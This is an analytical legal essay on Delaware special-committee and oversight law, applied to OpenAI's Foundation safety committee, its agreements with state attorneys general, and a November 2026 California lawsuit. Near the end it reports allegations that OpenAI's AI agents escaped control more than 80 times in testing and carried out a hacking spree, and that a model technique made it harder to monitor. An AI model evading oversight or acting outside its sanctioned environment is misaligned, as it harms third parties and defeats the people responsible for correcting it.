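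The judges agreed on the law and had the same record, but they divided three to two on whether this committee was good enough. The dissenters would have deferred to the trial judge, who had heard six days of evidence and found the committee informed, active and loyal.

The *Tremont* court also held that Valhi, as controller, did not have to disclose Salomon's advice about the discount, because parties bargaining at arm's length do not reveal their own weaknesses. The court thought the better question was whether an informed committee should have discovered the issue itself. An adviser with no ties to Simmons would have had less reason to avoid it.

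### A mandate to evaluate

In 2004 Grupo México, a mining group, proposed to sell its 99 per cent stake in a private company, Minera México, to Southern Peru Copper, a listed company that it also controlled. It asked for new Southern Peru shares worth about $3.1 billion. Southern Peru's board formed a committee of four directors and authorised it to "evaluate" the proposal, but did not expressly empower it to negotiate or to look for a different deal.

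An early analysis by the committee's bankers at Goldman Sachs valued Minera at roughly $1.7 billion, which gave them reason to doubt the price. A buyer at arm's length would have made a much lower offer or walked away. The committee and its bankers instead compared the two companies' relative values, using assumptions that put Southern Peru's shares below their market price. This made paying with a large number of shares look reasonable. After eight months the committee agreed to issue 67.2 million shares, then worth about $3.1 billion, almost exactly what Grupo México had first asked for.

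Leo Strine, who had written *Oracle* and was by then the Court of Chancery's chief judge, ruled against Grupo México in *In re Southern Peru* (2011). He accepted that the special committee's members were competent and had reputable advisers, but found that they had fallen into a "controlled mindset", treating the controller's proposal as the only possible deal and looking for ways to justify it. He awarded $1.26 billion in damages, which interest raised to just over $2 billion, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the award in 2012.

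The members bargained and obtained some changes to the terms, but their narrow mandate affected how they understood their job. Directors who are told only to evaluate a proposal can easily end up asking how to make it acceptable, when they should also ask whether the corporation needs it. An earlier committee, in *Rabkin v. Olin* (1990), had an even narrower mandate, since it could decide only whether a non-negotiable offer was financially fair. The burden of proof also stayed with the defendants in *Rabkin*, as Holland recounted in *Lynch*.

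One member of the Southern Peru committee worked for the family behind a large minority stockholder that hoped to sell its own shares. The transaction made selling them easier, which gave him another reason to want a deal. He owed Grupo México nothing, so his case shows that a committee member can be independent of the controller and still have a stake in approving a deal.

### A committee misled

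David Murdock owned about 40 per cent of Dole Food, the fruit company, and was its chairman and chief executive. In June 2013 he offered to buy the rest for $12 a share. Dole's board formed a committee of outside directors, who hired their own lawyers and the investment bank Lazard. Murdock agreed that the deal would need approval from both the committee and the other stockholders. The committee raised the price to $13.50, and the other stockholders narrowly approved the deal.

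Dole's president and general counsel, C. Michael Carter, was also Murdock's right-hand man. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found after a trial that Carter had held down the share price before Murdock's offer by publicly understating how much Dole could save after selling part of its business. Carter then gave the committee projections he knew were too low, while Murdock's advisers and lenders received better ones. He also tried to restrict the committee's powers, but its members resisted. The committee and Lazard distrusted his projections and prepared their own, but they could not correct for facts he had hidden.

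In *In re Dole Food* (2015), Laster praised the committee's independence and diligence, and accepted that $13.50 a share might fall within the range of fair prices. He still held Murdock and Carter liable for another $2.74 a share, about $148 million in total, because their fraud had deprived the committee of accurate information. With that information, the committee might have obtained a higher price or refused the deal.

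*Dole* and *Tremont* differ in who withheld the information. Valhi was the other party to a bargain and did not have to disclose its weaknesses, whereas Carter was an officer of Dole and owed its board honest information about its own business. *Special Negotiating Committees* (2007), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, makes a similar distinction. Courts ask whether interested parties gave the committee all material facts about the transaction and the corporation, including up-to-date internal projections, but do not typically expect a buyer to reveal the highest price it would pay. They also ask whether the committee had enough time to evaluate the proposal and respond.

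### Every member, or most of them?

For twenty years after *Lynch*, a controller's deal faced entire fairness review even with a flawless committee, which could only shift the burden of proof. The court reasoned that the controller remains in charge whatever the committee decides, so anyone asked to approve the deal may fear retaliation, such as an end to dividends or a later buyout on worse terms. Quoting an earlier ruling, Holland wrote that "no court could be certain" that the result matched what truly independent parties would have agreed.

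In 2014 the court offered controllers a way to obtain the business judgement rule. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43.4 per cent of M&F Worldwide and wanted to buy the rest. It promised from the start not to proceed unless both a special committee and a majority of the other stockholders approved. The price rose from $24 to $25 a share, and holders of 65.4 per cent of the other shares voted in favour. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp* (2014), known as *MFW*, set six conditions for deferring to such a buyout:

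1. The controller makes the deal conditional on approval by both a special committee and a majority of the minority stockholders.
2. The committee is independent.
3. The committee can freely choose its own advisers and can say no definitively.
4. The committee meets its duty of care in negotiating a fair price.
5. The minority stockholders cast an informed vote.
6. Nobody coerces the minority stockholders.

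The committee bargains for the stockholders, who are too scattered to do it themselves, and the stockholders can reject any deal the committee accepts. A controller that promises at the outset not to bypass either group also gives up the threat that Alcatel used against Lynch's committee.

The second condition left open whether every committee member had to be independent or only most of them. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that question in *In re Match Group* (2024), a dispute over the separation of Match Group, which runs dating apps, from its controller, IAC. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, Match stockholders alleged that IAC had gained at their expense. The defendants replied that they had followed *MFW* because a "separation committee" and Match's unaffiliated stockholders had approved the deal. One of the committee's three members had been IAC's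 chief financial officer. The Court of Chancery thought two independent members were enough and dismissed the case.

The Supreme Court reversed, holding that every member of the committee must be independent. It also held that *MFW* covers any transaction in which a controller stands on both sides and receives a benefit that other stockholders do not share. A controller that used only a committee or only a stockholder vote could still shift the burden of proof, but courts would still review the transaction for entire fairness.

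If only a majority of members had to be independent, one compromised member could still do a lot of damage. He would hear his colleagues' doubts, help choose their advisers and learn the lowest terms they would accept. In *Tremont*, the most compromised member did the negotiating. But if every member must be independent, one director's overlooked friendship can expose a sound deal to years of litigation, even when the other two directors who approved it were unquestionably independent.

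### The committee procedure since 2025

Less than a year after *Match*, the Delaware legislature overrode it by passing SB 21, which also defined disinterested directors. Under section 144(b) of the Delaware Code, most transactions with a controller are now protected from damages and court orders if either a committee properly approves them or the disinterested stockholders vote for them. Without either approval, the defendants must show that the transaction was fair. A "going private transaction", in which a controller typically buys out the other stockholders, still needs both approvals unless the defendants can prove it fair.

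To use the committee route, the board must expressly give the committee authority to reject the transaction and either to negotiate it or to oversee the negotiations. The committee must have at least two members, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested. All of them must know the material facts, including what the controller stands to gain. A majority of "the disinterested directors then serving on the committee" must then approve or recommend the transaction in good faith and without gross negligence. In Delaware, gross negligence means roughly a reckless indifference to the facts.

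The statute requires the board to determine that every committee member is disinterested, so it does not allow a committee of two disinterested directors and three conflicted ones. Law firms' summaries can be read to allow one. Bookout and colleagues describe approval by a majority of directors on "a committee with at least two disinterested directors", and Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) uses nearly the same words.

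However, the board does not have to be right about every member's independence. In a footnote in *Clearway*, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that a judge may still defer to the committee's decision if a majority of the members the judge considers independent approved it.

If all three members of a committee approve a deal and a judge later finds that one had a conflict, the other two votes are enough under the statute, whereas under *Match* the conflicted member would have disqualified the committee. If the vote was instead two to one, with the conflicted member in the majority, the other two members split evenly. A majority of the disinterested directors therefore did not approve the deal, and the committee's vote does not bring it within the safe harbour.

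Section 144(a) has a similar procedure for conflicts that do not involve a controller. It covers a corporation's dealings with its own directors or officers, and with other organisations where they serve as directors or officers. If at least half the board is disinterested, those directors can approve the transaction, even if they are too few for a quorum. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two directors must approve or recommend the transaction, and again the board must have determined that each committee member is disinterested.

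Unlike *MFW*, the committee route does not require the controller to accept the conditions at the outset. Even when a committee has approved a transaction under the safe harbour, a person can still ask a court to block it for breaching the corporation's charter or bylaws, or for violating an agreement or government order that binds the corporation.

### Is the new rule too lenient?

Six weeks after Delaware's governor signed SB 21, Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy stockholder, challenged the law. Clearway had agreed to buy an asset connected with an Idaho wind project from its majority stockholder for $107 million, and the price had risen to $117 million by closing. A committee of directors approved the purchase, but the minority stockholders did not vote on it. Rutledge said Clearway had overpaid.

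He also argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally removed part of the Court of Chancery's power to grant relief. He said the act had wiped out claims that stockholders already held, because it applied to earlier transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these claims and still decides whether a transaction meets the statute's conditions. The legislature had changed the standard of review, and it had altered fiduciary law before, for example by letting corporations protect directors from damages for carelessness.

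The court ruled that the legislature could make this choice, without deciding whether the choice was wise. Judges presume that statutes are constitutional and strike them down only in clear cases. The court also did not decide whether Clearway's committee met the conditions, so Rutledge could continue his case under the new standard.

*Clearway* also did not fully settle who counts as a controller. The statute's definition includes anyone with the right to choose a majority of the directors, however few shares they own. Some lawyers argue that this definition applies only when defendants use the safe harbour, and that the older judge-made tests of control otherwise survive. In *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), Debevoise read the court's language as suggesting, though not definitively, that the statute replaces the older tests.

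Supporters of SB 21 value predictability. Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* told companies that they could now rely on the safe harbours with confidence, but advised them to document why each decision-maker was disinterested and what information each received. Potter Anderson, which represented Delaware in *Clearway*, said the act followed concerns about corporations moving elsewhere, and that its backers also wanted to protect the revenue the state collects from franchise taxes and fees.

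Neff, Gerber and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that opponents called the act unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware law. The Supreme Court's earlier reasoning in *Lynch* and *Tremont* helps their case. The court refused to treat a committee's approval as sufficient in those cases because the controller would still have power over the company afterward. The legislature did not remove that danger, but it decided that avoiding it was no longer worth the litigation.

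The act weakens the lessons of some older cases more than others. Alcatel and Murdock were both buying out the other stockholders, so each would still need both a committee and a stockholder vote. Dole's committee would not have protected Murdock anyway, because its members did not know the material facts. Southern Peru's committee would probably fail too, because the board had not expressly given it authority to negotiate and reject the deal.

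*Tremont* is a harder case. A judge today would probably reject any finding that Stein and Stafford were disinterested, given how much they had recently earned from Simmons's companies. That might leave Boushka, whose fee was only $20,000, as the only disinterested member. If the board had determined that all three were disinterested, a literal reading could treat Boushka's single vote as a majority of the disinterested directors. A judge might resist that reading or find that Boushka had been grossly negligent. The committee route does not mention advisers, so the advisers' ties to Simmons would matter only indirectly, as evidence about the members' good faith or care.

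The statute is also weak on threats to committees. It requires a stockholder vote to be "uncoerced" but does not use that word about committees. A challenger would have to argue that members who approved a deal under threat had not acted in good faith, or had never really had authority to reject it. Bad faith would be hard to argue in Kertz's case, because he seems to have sincerely believed that a bad deal was better for Lynch's stockholders than the alternative Alcatel had threatened.

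Much of the evidence against these committees also emerged only through litigation. Kertz testified about his doubts at trial, and Carter's conduct at Dole came out after stockholders sued. Letting judges dismiss more cases early will reduce the cost of defending sound deals, but it will also protect some committees that only looked independent. The critics are right that the act is more lenient on composition, advisers and pressure, but its text is about as strict as the older cases on mandate and information.

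### A checklist

A special committee is not always the best way to handle a conflict of interest. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Use of Special Committees in Conflict Transactions* (2019) warns that a committee can leave a company with an inefficient structure that is hard to unwind, and that conflicted directors can sometimes recuse themselves instead. When a board uses a committee, the cases suggest five tests. They best fit a committee negotiating with a controlling shareholder, but each concerns whether the committee's members could really have refused.

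| Requirement | What to ask | Main cases | Section 144(b)(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Is every member free of ties to those who want the deal, and of any stake in its going ahead? Do all the members take part in the work? | *Tremont*, *Southern Peru*, *Match* | The board must determine that each member is disinterested, and a majority of those who really are must approve |
| Mandate | Can the committee negotiate, consider alternatives and give a final refusal? | *Southern Peru*, *MFW* | The board must expressly delegate authority to negotiate, or oversee negotiations, and to reject |
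| Advisers | Did the members choose their own lawyers and experts, and are those advisers free of ties to the controller and management? | *Tremont*, *MFW* | No express requirement |
| Information | Do the members have accurate, current information in time to use it, and can they check what management tells them? | *Tremont*, *Dole* | All members must know the material facts |
| Freedom from retaliation | Can anyone bypass the committee, or punish its members or the stockholders for a refusal? | *Lynch*, *MFW* | No express requirement for committees |

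## Does this law reach a decision to release a model?

Delaware judges use the rules on special committees mainly to decide how closely to examine a conflicted deal after a board has approved it. Nearly all the cases involve a purchase, sale or merger with a controller on the other side.

When the company releases a model, it sells access to customers, not to the Foundation. If the launch goes well, the Foundation gains through the value of its shares, as every other stockholder does. A judge would normally treat the launch as an ordinary business decision, like opening a factory, and apply the business judgement rule. The safe harbour for controllers' transactions would not apply, because the launch would not be such a transaction.

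The fairness test is also poorly suited to a model release. After the *Dole* trial, Laster could calculate how much more stockholders should have received for each share. A release has no share price to correct, and the people a dangerous model harms may not own stock. Judges can block a deal before it closes, but only if someone with the right to sue learns of it in time.

Special committee law would apply more directly if OpenAI changed the safety committee's powers. The committee's approval right over the company is supposed to rest on a contract between the Foundation and the company. If the two rewrote that contract to weaken the right, they would be dealing with each other while sharing nine directors, much as Signal and UOP did in *Weinberger*. A judge could then ask whether anyone without a seat on the company's board had negotiated on the Foundation's behalf.

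No judge would cancel a model release just because the safety committee failed a test designed for mergers, so the cases are useful here mainly as evidence of how directors behave under pressure. The directors in *Southern Peru* started looking for reasons to approve a deal partly because their board had asked them only to evaluate it. Safety committee members who are asked only whether a model meets its risk thresholds could likewise start looking for reasons to approve its release.

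### The duty of oversight

The closest Delaware doctrine is the duty of oversight, which concerns harm that directors failed to prevent. It began with *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had made payments to doctors that federal prosecutors regarded as illegal rewards for referring patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments, then agreed to settle for modest changes to the company's compliance procedures.

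Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement because he thought the claims were weak. He reasoned that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them about legal compliance, but only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight makes them liable. He called oversight liability "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A plaintiff must show either that the directors made no real attempt to create a reporting system, or that they created one and then consciously ignored it. In both cases the directors must have known they were not doing their job. The court treated such a failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, so directors cannot rely on the charter provisions that many corporations use to protect them from damages for carelessness.

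*Marchand v. Barnhill* showed that such a claim could survive an early motion to dismiss. Three people died in Blue Bell's 2015 listeria outbreak, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Drawing on the board's records, a stockholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board.

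Blue Bell's directors replied that the company followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court did not accept this as evidence that the board itself had tried to monitor safety. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so the court considered food safety "mission critical" and expected the directors to try to oversee it themselves.

*In re Boeing* (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors heard about it only when managers chose to raise it. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed claims to proceed that the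 directors had failed to create a system to monitor safety and had ignored a warning. The directors' insurers paid a $237.5 million settlement, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duties.

The court did not say in either case what the directors should have decided about safety. Boeing's directors would have had a much stronger defence if they had investigated the first crash and sincerely concluded that the aircraft could keep flying, even though that conclusion would have been wrong.

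A later case involved SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business. The board had assigned it to two committees, but the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became known. He still dismissed the suit, reasoning that poor reporting was not bad faith and that the directors had not knowingly allowed the company to break the law.

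On this point OpenAI looks more like SolarWinds than Blue Bell because it has a board committee dedicated to safety and security. That would help directors defend themselves even if the committee never stopped a release. A plaintiff would have a better chance by showing that members saw clear warnings and consciously ignored them.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, may strengthen such a claim. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026. Directors who knowingly let the company release a model in breach of that framework could therefore be letting it break the law, which Delaware courts treat as disloyalty even when the release is profitable. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the framework for being narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and for largely covering models deployed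 externally. OpenAI can therefore break some of its voluntary promises without facing penalties under SB 53.

It is also unclear which board a court would examine. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, but the company's directors also have an oversight duty. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI calls for company committees on audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance, but not one devoted to safety. The company's directors would presumably answer that they rely on the Foundation's committee and that its chair observes their meetings. A judge might accept this, but Delaware courts do not seem to have ruled on a case in which a company left its most important risk to a committee of its controller.

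### Who could sue, and for what

A lawsuit could arise if the committee let through a model it should have stopped, or if the company released a model that the committee had ordered halted. The second case would be much easier to litigate, because a judge would have to decide only whether the halt was binding, not whether the model was safe.

| Who might sue | What gives them standing | Likely standard of review | Main remedy |
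|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders suing for the company | They own shares, and the board could not fairly consider their demand | Business judgement rule, or bad faith for an oversight claim | Damages paid to the company |
| Stockholders enforcing the duty to balance interests | They own 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed | Whether the decision was informed, disinterested and within reason | A declaration or court order |
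| The Foundation | It is a party to the contract with the company | Ordinary contract law | An order enforcing the halt |
| A single Foundation director | Doubtful in Delaware | The same as for the Foundation | The same as for the Foundation |
| Attorneys general | They protect the charity's beneficiaries and assets | Deference, unless directors were conflicted or acted in bad faith | Court orders, and damages paid to the Foundation |

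Stockholders have little reason to complain about a release that makes money. If the release ended in disaster, they could bring an oversight claim for the company's own losses, such as fines, legal costs and lost business. Outsiders harmed by the model would receive nothing from the suit.

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests only if together they own at least 2 per cent of its shares. If the Foundation still owns 26 per cent, the value of its stake in September 2026 implies that 2 per cent is worth around $15 billion. Microsoft could meet that threshold, but hardly any member of the public could. Once the company lists its shares, plaintiffs will need only $2 million worth.

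The threshold may not apply to a safety decision. On safety and security issues, the mission-only clause in the company's charter replaces the usual balancing of interests, so a stockholder could argue that a suit to enforce the clause is not a suit about balancing. The directors would probably reply that the clause only determines how they must balance those interests.

Even if the threshold did apply, the test would be lenient to the directors. They satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least one person "of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Plaintiffs might have a better claim under the mission-only clause if they argued that the directors knowingly let revenue influence a safety decision, because the business judgement rule does not protect deliberate violations of a charter. To prove this, they would need evidence of the directors'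 reasons, perhaps from minutes or emails.

The clause protects directors more when they halt a model than when they release one. Stockholders might sue over a halt that cost the company billions, but the charter forbids its directors to consider that loss in a safety decision, so the plaintiffs would have little to argue as long as the safety concern was sincere. The dual directors therefore face less legal risk when they refuse a release than their two sets of duties might suggest.

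If the company ignored a halt, the Foundation could sue to enforce its contract and ask a judge to order the company to withdraw the model. But the Foundation's board would normally decide whether to sue, and most of its members would be suing their own company.

Kolter or Christiano might want to sue without the others' agreement. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no stock bring a derivative suit, partly because stockholders could already bring one. The Foundation has no stockholders, so a director could argue that this reasoning does not apply to it. An opponent could reply that the attorney general can sue for a charity. California lets individual directors of its own public benefit nonprofits sue over a breach of charitable trust, but the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. A director who could not sue could still take the evidence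 to an attorney general.

The attorneys general have the clearest right to sue over the Foundation's conduct, but they could not substitute their own judgement about whether a model was safe. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a family's charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should assess a charity's directors under corporate law, deferring to valid decisions as they would to those of a business but examining conflicted dealings more closely. An attorney general who thought the committee should have stopped a model would therefore have to show that its members were disloyal, acted in bad faith or were grossly careless.

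If she succeeded, a judge could order the directors to change how they made decisions or to compensate the Foundation. Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers, though this seems very unlikely over a single release.

California's attorney general has similar authority over charitable assets in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued, citing California cases, that he is "authorized and required" to ensure OpenAI uses its assets for charitable purposes. In practice, though, attorneys general have wide discretion over which charities to pursue, and the petitioners could not file that claim for him.

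Other outsiders need their own legal claim. On 12 November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Such groups cannot enforce the duties that the Foundation's directors owe to the Foundation. If they sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, then unlike the attorney general, they must show that they lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct.

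### Enforcing the agreements with the attorneys general

The California MOU gives the state a contract it can enforce, in addition to the general powers it already has over charities. The California Attorney General agreed not to object to the recapitalisation "in reliance on" a list of representations by OpenAI, including those on the safety committee. That commitment also depended on OpenAI not having left out any material facts. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the MOU ends only if both parties consent in writing.

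The text favours reading the representations as a continuing obligation, because it states that the parties have "agreed" to the list and that the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to halt releases. OpenAI could still argue that the representations described a structure it had to create only once, in October 2025, and that it did so.

The agreement specifies no penalty for a breach. The state would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. It could also argue that its non-objection no longer stands because OpenAI broke the conditions, but judges would be reluctant to unwind a recapitalisation after investors had relied on it for a year or more. The only parties to the agreement are the attorney general and the Foundation, so the state would probably have to enforce it against the company through the Foundation, which controls the company.

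The MOU protects the committee's authority but does not require the committee to use it. If members approved a dangerous model after a sincere review, OpenAI would have kept its promise. The state's best argument would be that the members had broken a separate promise to act with loyalty and care, but that claim would again fall under Delaware's deferential standards. A breach would be much easier to prove if the company released a model that the committee had halted, because OpenAI promised in the MOU that the committee would have an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

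The state can act on a breach only after it learns of it. The Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and it must promptly provide the contract that creates the approval right and any material amendments. It must give 21 days' written notice before consenting to certain larger changes, such as a change of control, a new company mission or a reduction in its special voting rights. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change.

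None of these duties covers an individual release. OpenAI does not have to tell the state that a launch is coming, that the safety committee has halted one, or that someone has overruled the committee. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must do so twice a year. The agreement does not require such meetings with the safety committee, though officials could ask about its work at the other meetings.

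Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers, or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security" issues. That definition affects both the approval right and the mission-only clause. If OpenAI classed the timing of a launch as a commercial question, for example, it could argue that neither applied.

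Delaware's agreement has largely the same content but a different form. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on the condition that OpenAI make a list of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's account of them includes the committee's power to halt releases and advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but mentions no court or remedy. Not For Private Gain compared the two agreements clause by clause and found most of California's terms in Delaware's, apart from those tied to California, such as keeping the headquarters there.

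Delaware depends less than California on the wording of its agreement. The Foundation is a Delaware charity, and the state's attorney general already represents its beneficiaries, so she could sue its directors for disloyalty even if they had promised her nothing. California's contract is more explicit and names a court. If the company ignored a halt, California could sue on the contract while Delaware sued the directors.

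In an Economic Security Project press release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California, part of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta to "revisit his agreement" before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The coalition wanted him to assess whether the Foundation's structure and its compliance with the MOU gave the public independent oversight. Bonta sued OpenAI later in 2026, but on different grounds.

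### California's lawsuit of November 2026

The lawsuit followed the cyberattack on Hugging Face in July. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November.

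The California Attorney General's complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It seeks civil penalties and court orders to end the danger.

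The caption lists no claim for breach of the MOU or under the state's charity supervision law. The complaint refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", and its introduction does not mention the MOU or the safety committee or allege a separate failure of oversight by the Foundation. The state has not given up such claims by leaving them out. The MOU preserves each party's rights in other litigation, and the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to base a claim on a violation of another law.

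Bonta probably had good reason to choose these claims. In a suit about directors' duties, he would have had to show what the safety committee's members knew and whether they acted in good faith, whereas the judge in a nuisance case can look directly at what OpenAI did and the danger it created. The business judgement rule protects directors from claims that they managed a corporation badly, but it does not excuse a corporation that breaks the law.

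OpenAI disputes the state's account. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the complaint accuses OpenAI of the opposite. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power has struggled to learn what happened inside OpenAI, and he would need the same kind of evidence to prove that the safety committee failed in its duties.

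The suit concerns testing, which takes place before a model is ready for release. A court order could therefore restrict OpenAI's work on a model that the safety committee had not yet reviewed for launch. The order would bind OpenAI regardless of how the committee's members voted.

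## Are the overlapping members conflicted when a release is at stake?

OpenAI can argue that the three safety committee members who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards have no conflict when they decide on a release, because they owe the same duty on both. The two organisations share a mission, and on safety and security issues the company's directors must consider only that mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" (agreement with the California Attorney General, 2025).

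The shared directors in *Weinberger* had a conflict because one of their corporations would benefit from a low price and the other from a high one. The mission-only clause is meant to remove that kind of conflict by charter, much as full ownership removed it in *Anadarko*. If Adam D'Angelo concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, he should vote to halt the release as a Foundation director and support the halt as a company director, even if it costs stockholders billions of dollars.

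The words "any other interest" are broad enough to exclude the interests of customers waiting for the model and employees whose shares would rise after a launch, except where those interests also bear on the mission. An ordinary public benefit corporation could not ignore its stockholders in this way, but OpenAI's can because section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law allows a charter to change how the board manages the business.

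Some critics of the restructuring saw value in this arrangement. The newsletter Obsolete reported in October 2025 that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the restructuring, counted the clause among the restructuring's "silver linings". Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the directors' duty to the mission partly made up for the overlap between the boards, because the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

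The argument is sound about duties. If everyone accepts that a launch is a safety question, a dual director has much less of a legal conflict than the shared directors in *Weinberger* had. But having the right duty does not remove a personal interest. A US federal judge must decide every case on the law alone, yet she must still step aside if she knows she owns even one share in a party. Likewise, the mission-only clause changes what directors may consider, but not what they own, whom they work with or what they have already approved.

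### Which decisions the clause covers

OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security issues", but the California MOU partly defines the term by applying the clause to "all actions and decisions" that safety committee members take in that role. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats those words as part of the definition. On that reading, once the committee takes up a launch, the company's directors cannot call it a commercial matter and resume weighing stockholders' interests.

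This protects releases that the committee reviews, but not decisions that never reach it. Someone must first decide that an issue belongs with the committee, and that person will often work for the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also cited a news report that the Astra model uses a technique that makes it smarter and more cost-efficient but harder to monitor. The company could treat adopting such a technique as an engineering decision about cost, in which case its directors must consider stockholders' interests, or as a safety decision about oversight, in which case they must ignore those interests.

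Directors can also weigh money in a safety decision as a means of serving the mission. A director who shares OpenAI's view that the mission and commercial success advance together could see lost revenue as lost research, or as an advantage for a less careful competitor, without considering stockholders at all. This reasoning may be sincere and, in some cases, right, which makes a breach of the clause hard to prove.

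By contrast, the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to assist it instead. Not For Private Gain infers that the mission could sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. However, the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the coalition believes it is not legally binding.

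### What the members own and whom they work for

The California MOU has stricter membership rules for the company's audit, compensation and nominating committees than for the safety committee. Only independent directors may sit on the first three, and the company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. On the safety committee, only the chair must stay off the company's board. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and asked it to publish the standard the board uses.

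In September 2026, shortly before Paul Christiano joined, the coalition counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Of those six, only D'Angelo appears to sit on the safety committee.

| Director | Commercial tie | On the safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences | No |
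| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres | No |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | No |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer | No |

The count is therefore more troubling for the full board than for the committee. OpenAI's description of its structure, which predates the count, lists Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent directors. Obsolete had argued in October 2025 that all three plausibly were not. Not For Private Gain accepted that the company's board meets the MOU's requirement of an independent majority if "independent" only excludes employees and managers, since Altman is the only director who is either. But the MOU's wording also excludes directors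 with relationships that could compromise their judgement.

**Adam D'Angelo.** Quora's Poe sells access to chatbots from several developers. If the committee halted an OpenAI model, neither Poe nor anyone else could offer it, and Poe would still have the other developers' models, so Quora would probably lose little from one halt. The bigger concern is that Quora depends on OpenAI for prices and access, and D'Angelo would be stopping a launch that matters to the managers who control those terms.

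According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites material from the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit, D'Angelo also personally owns equity in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker and OpenAI supplier. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California MOU. A short delay to one model would hardly threaten that contract, but frequent halts could reduce OpenAI's demand for computing power. Whether his stake is a material interest under Delaware law depends largely on its size, which the report card does not give.

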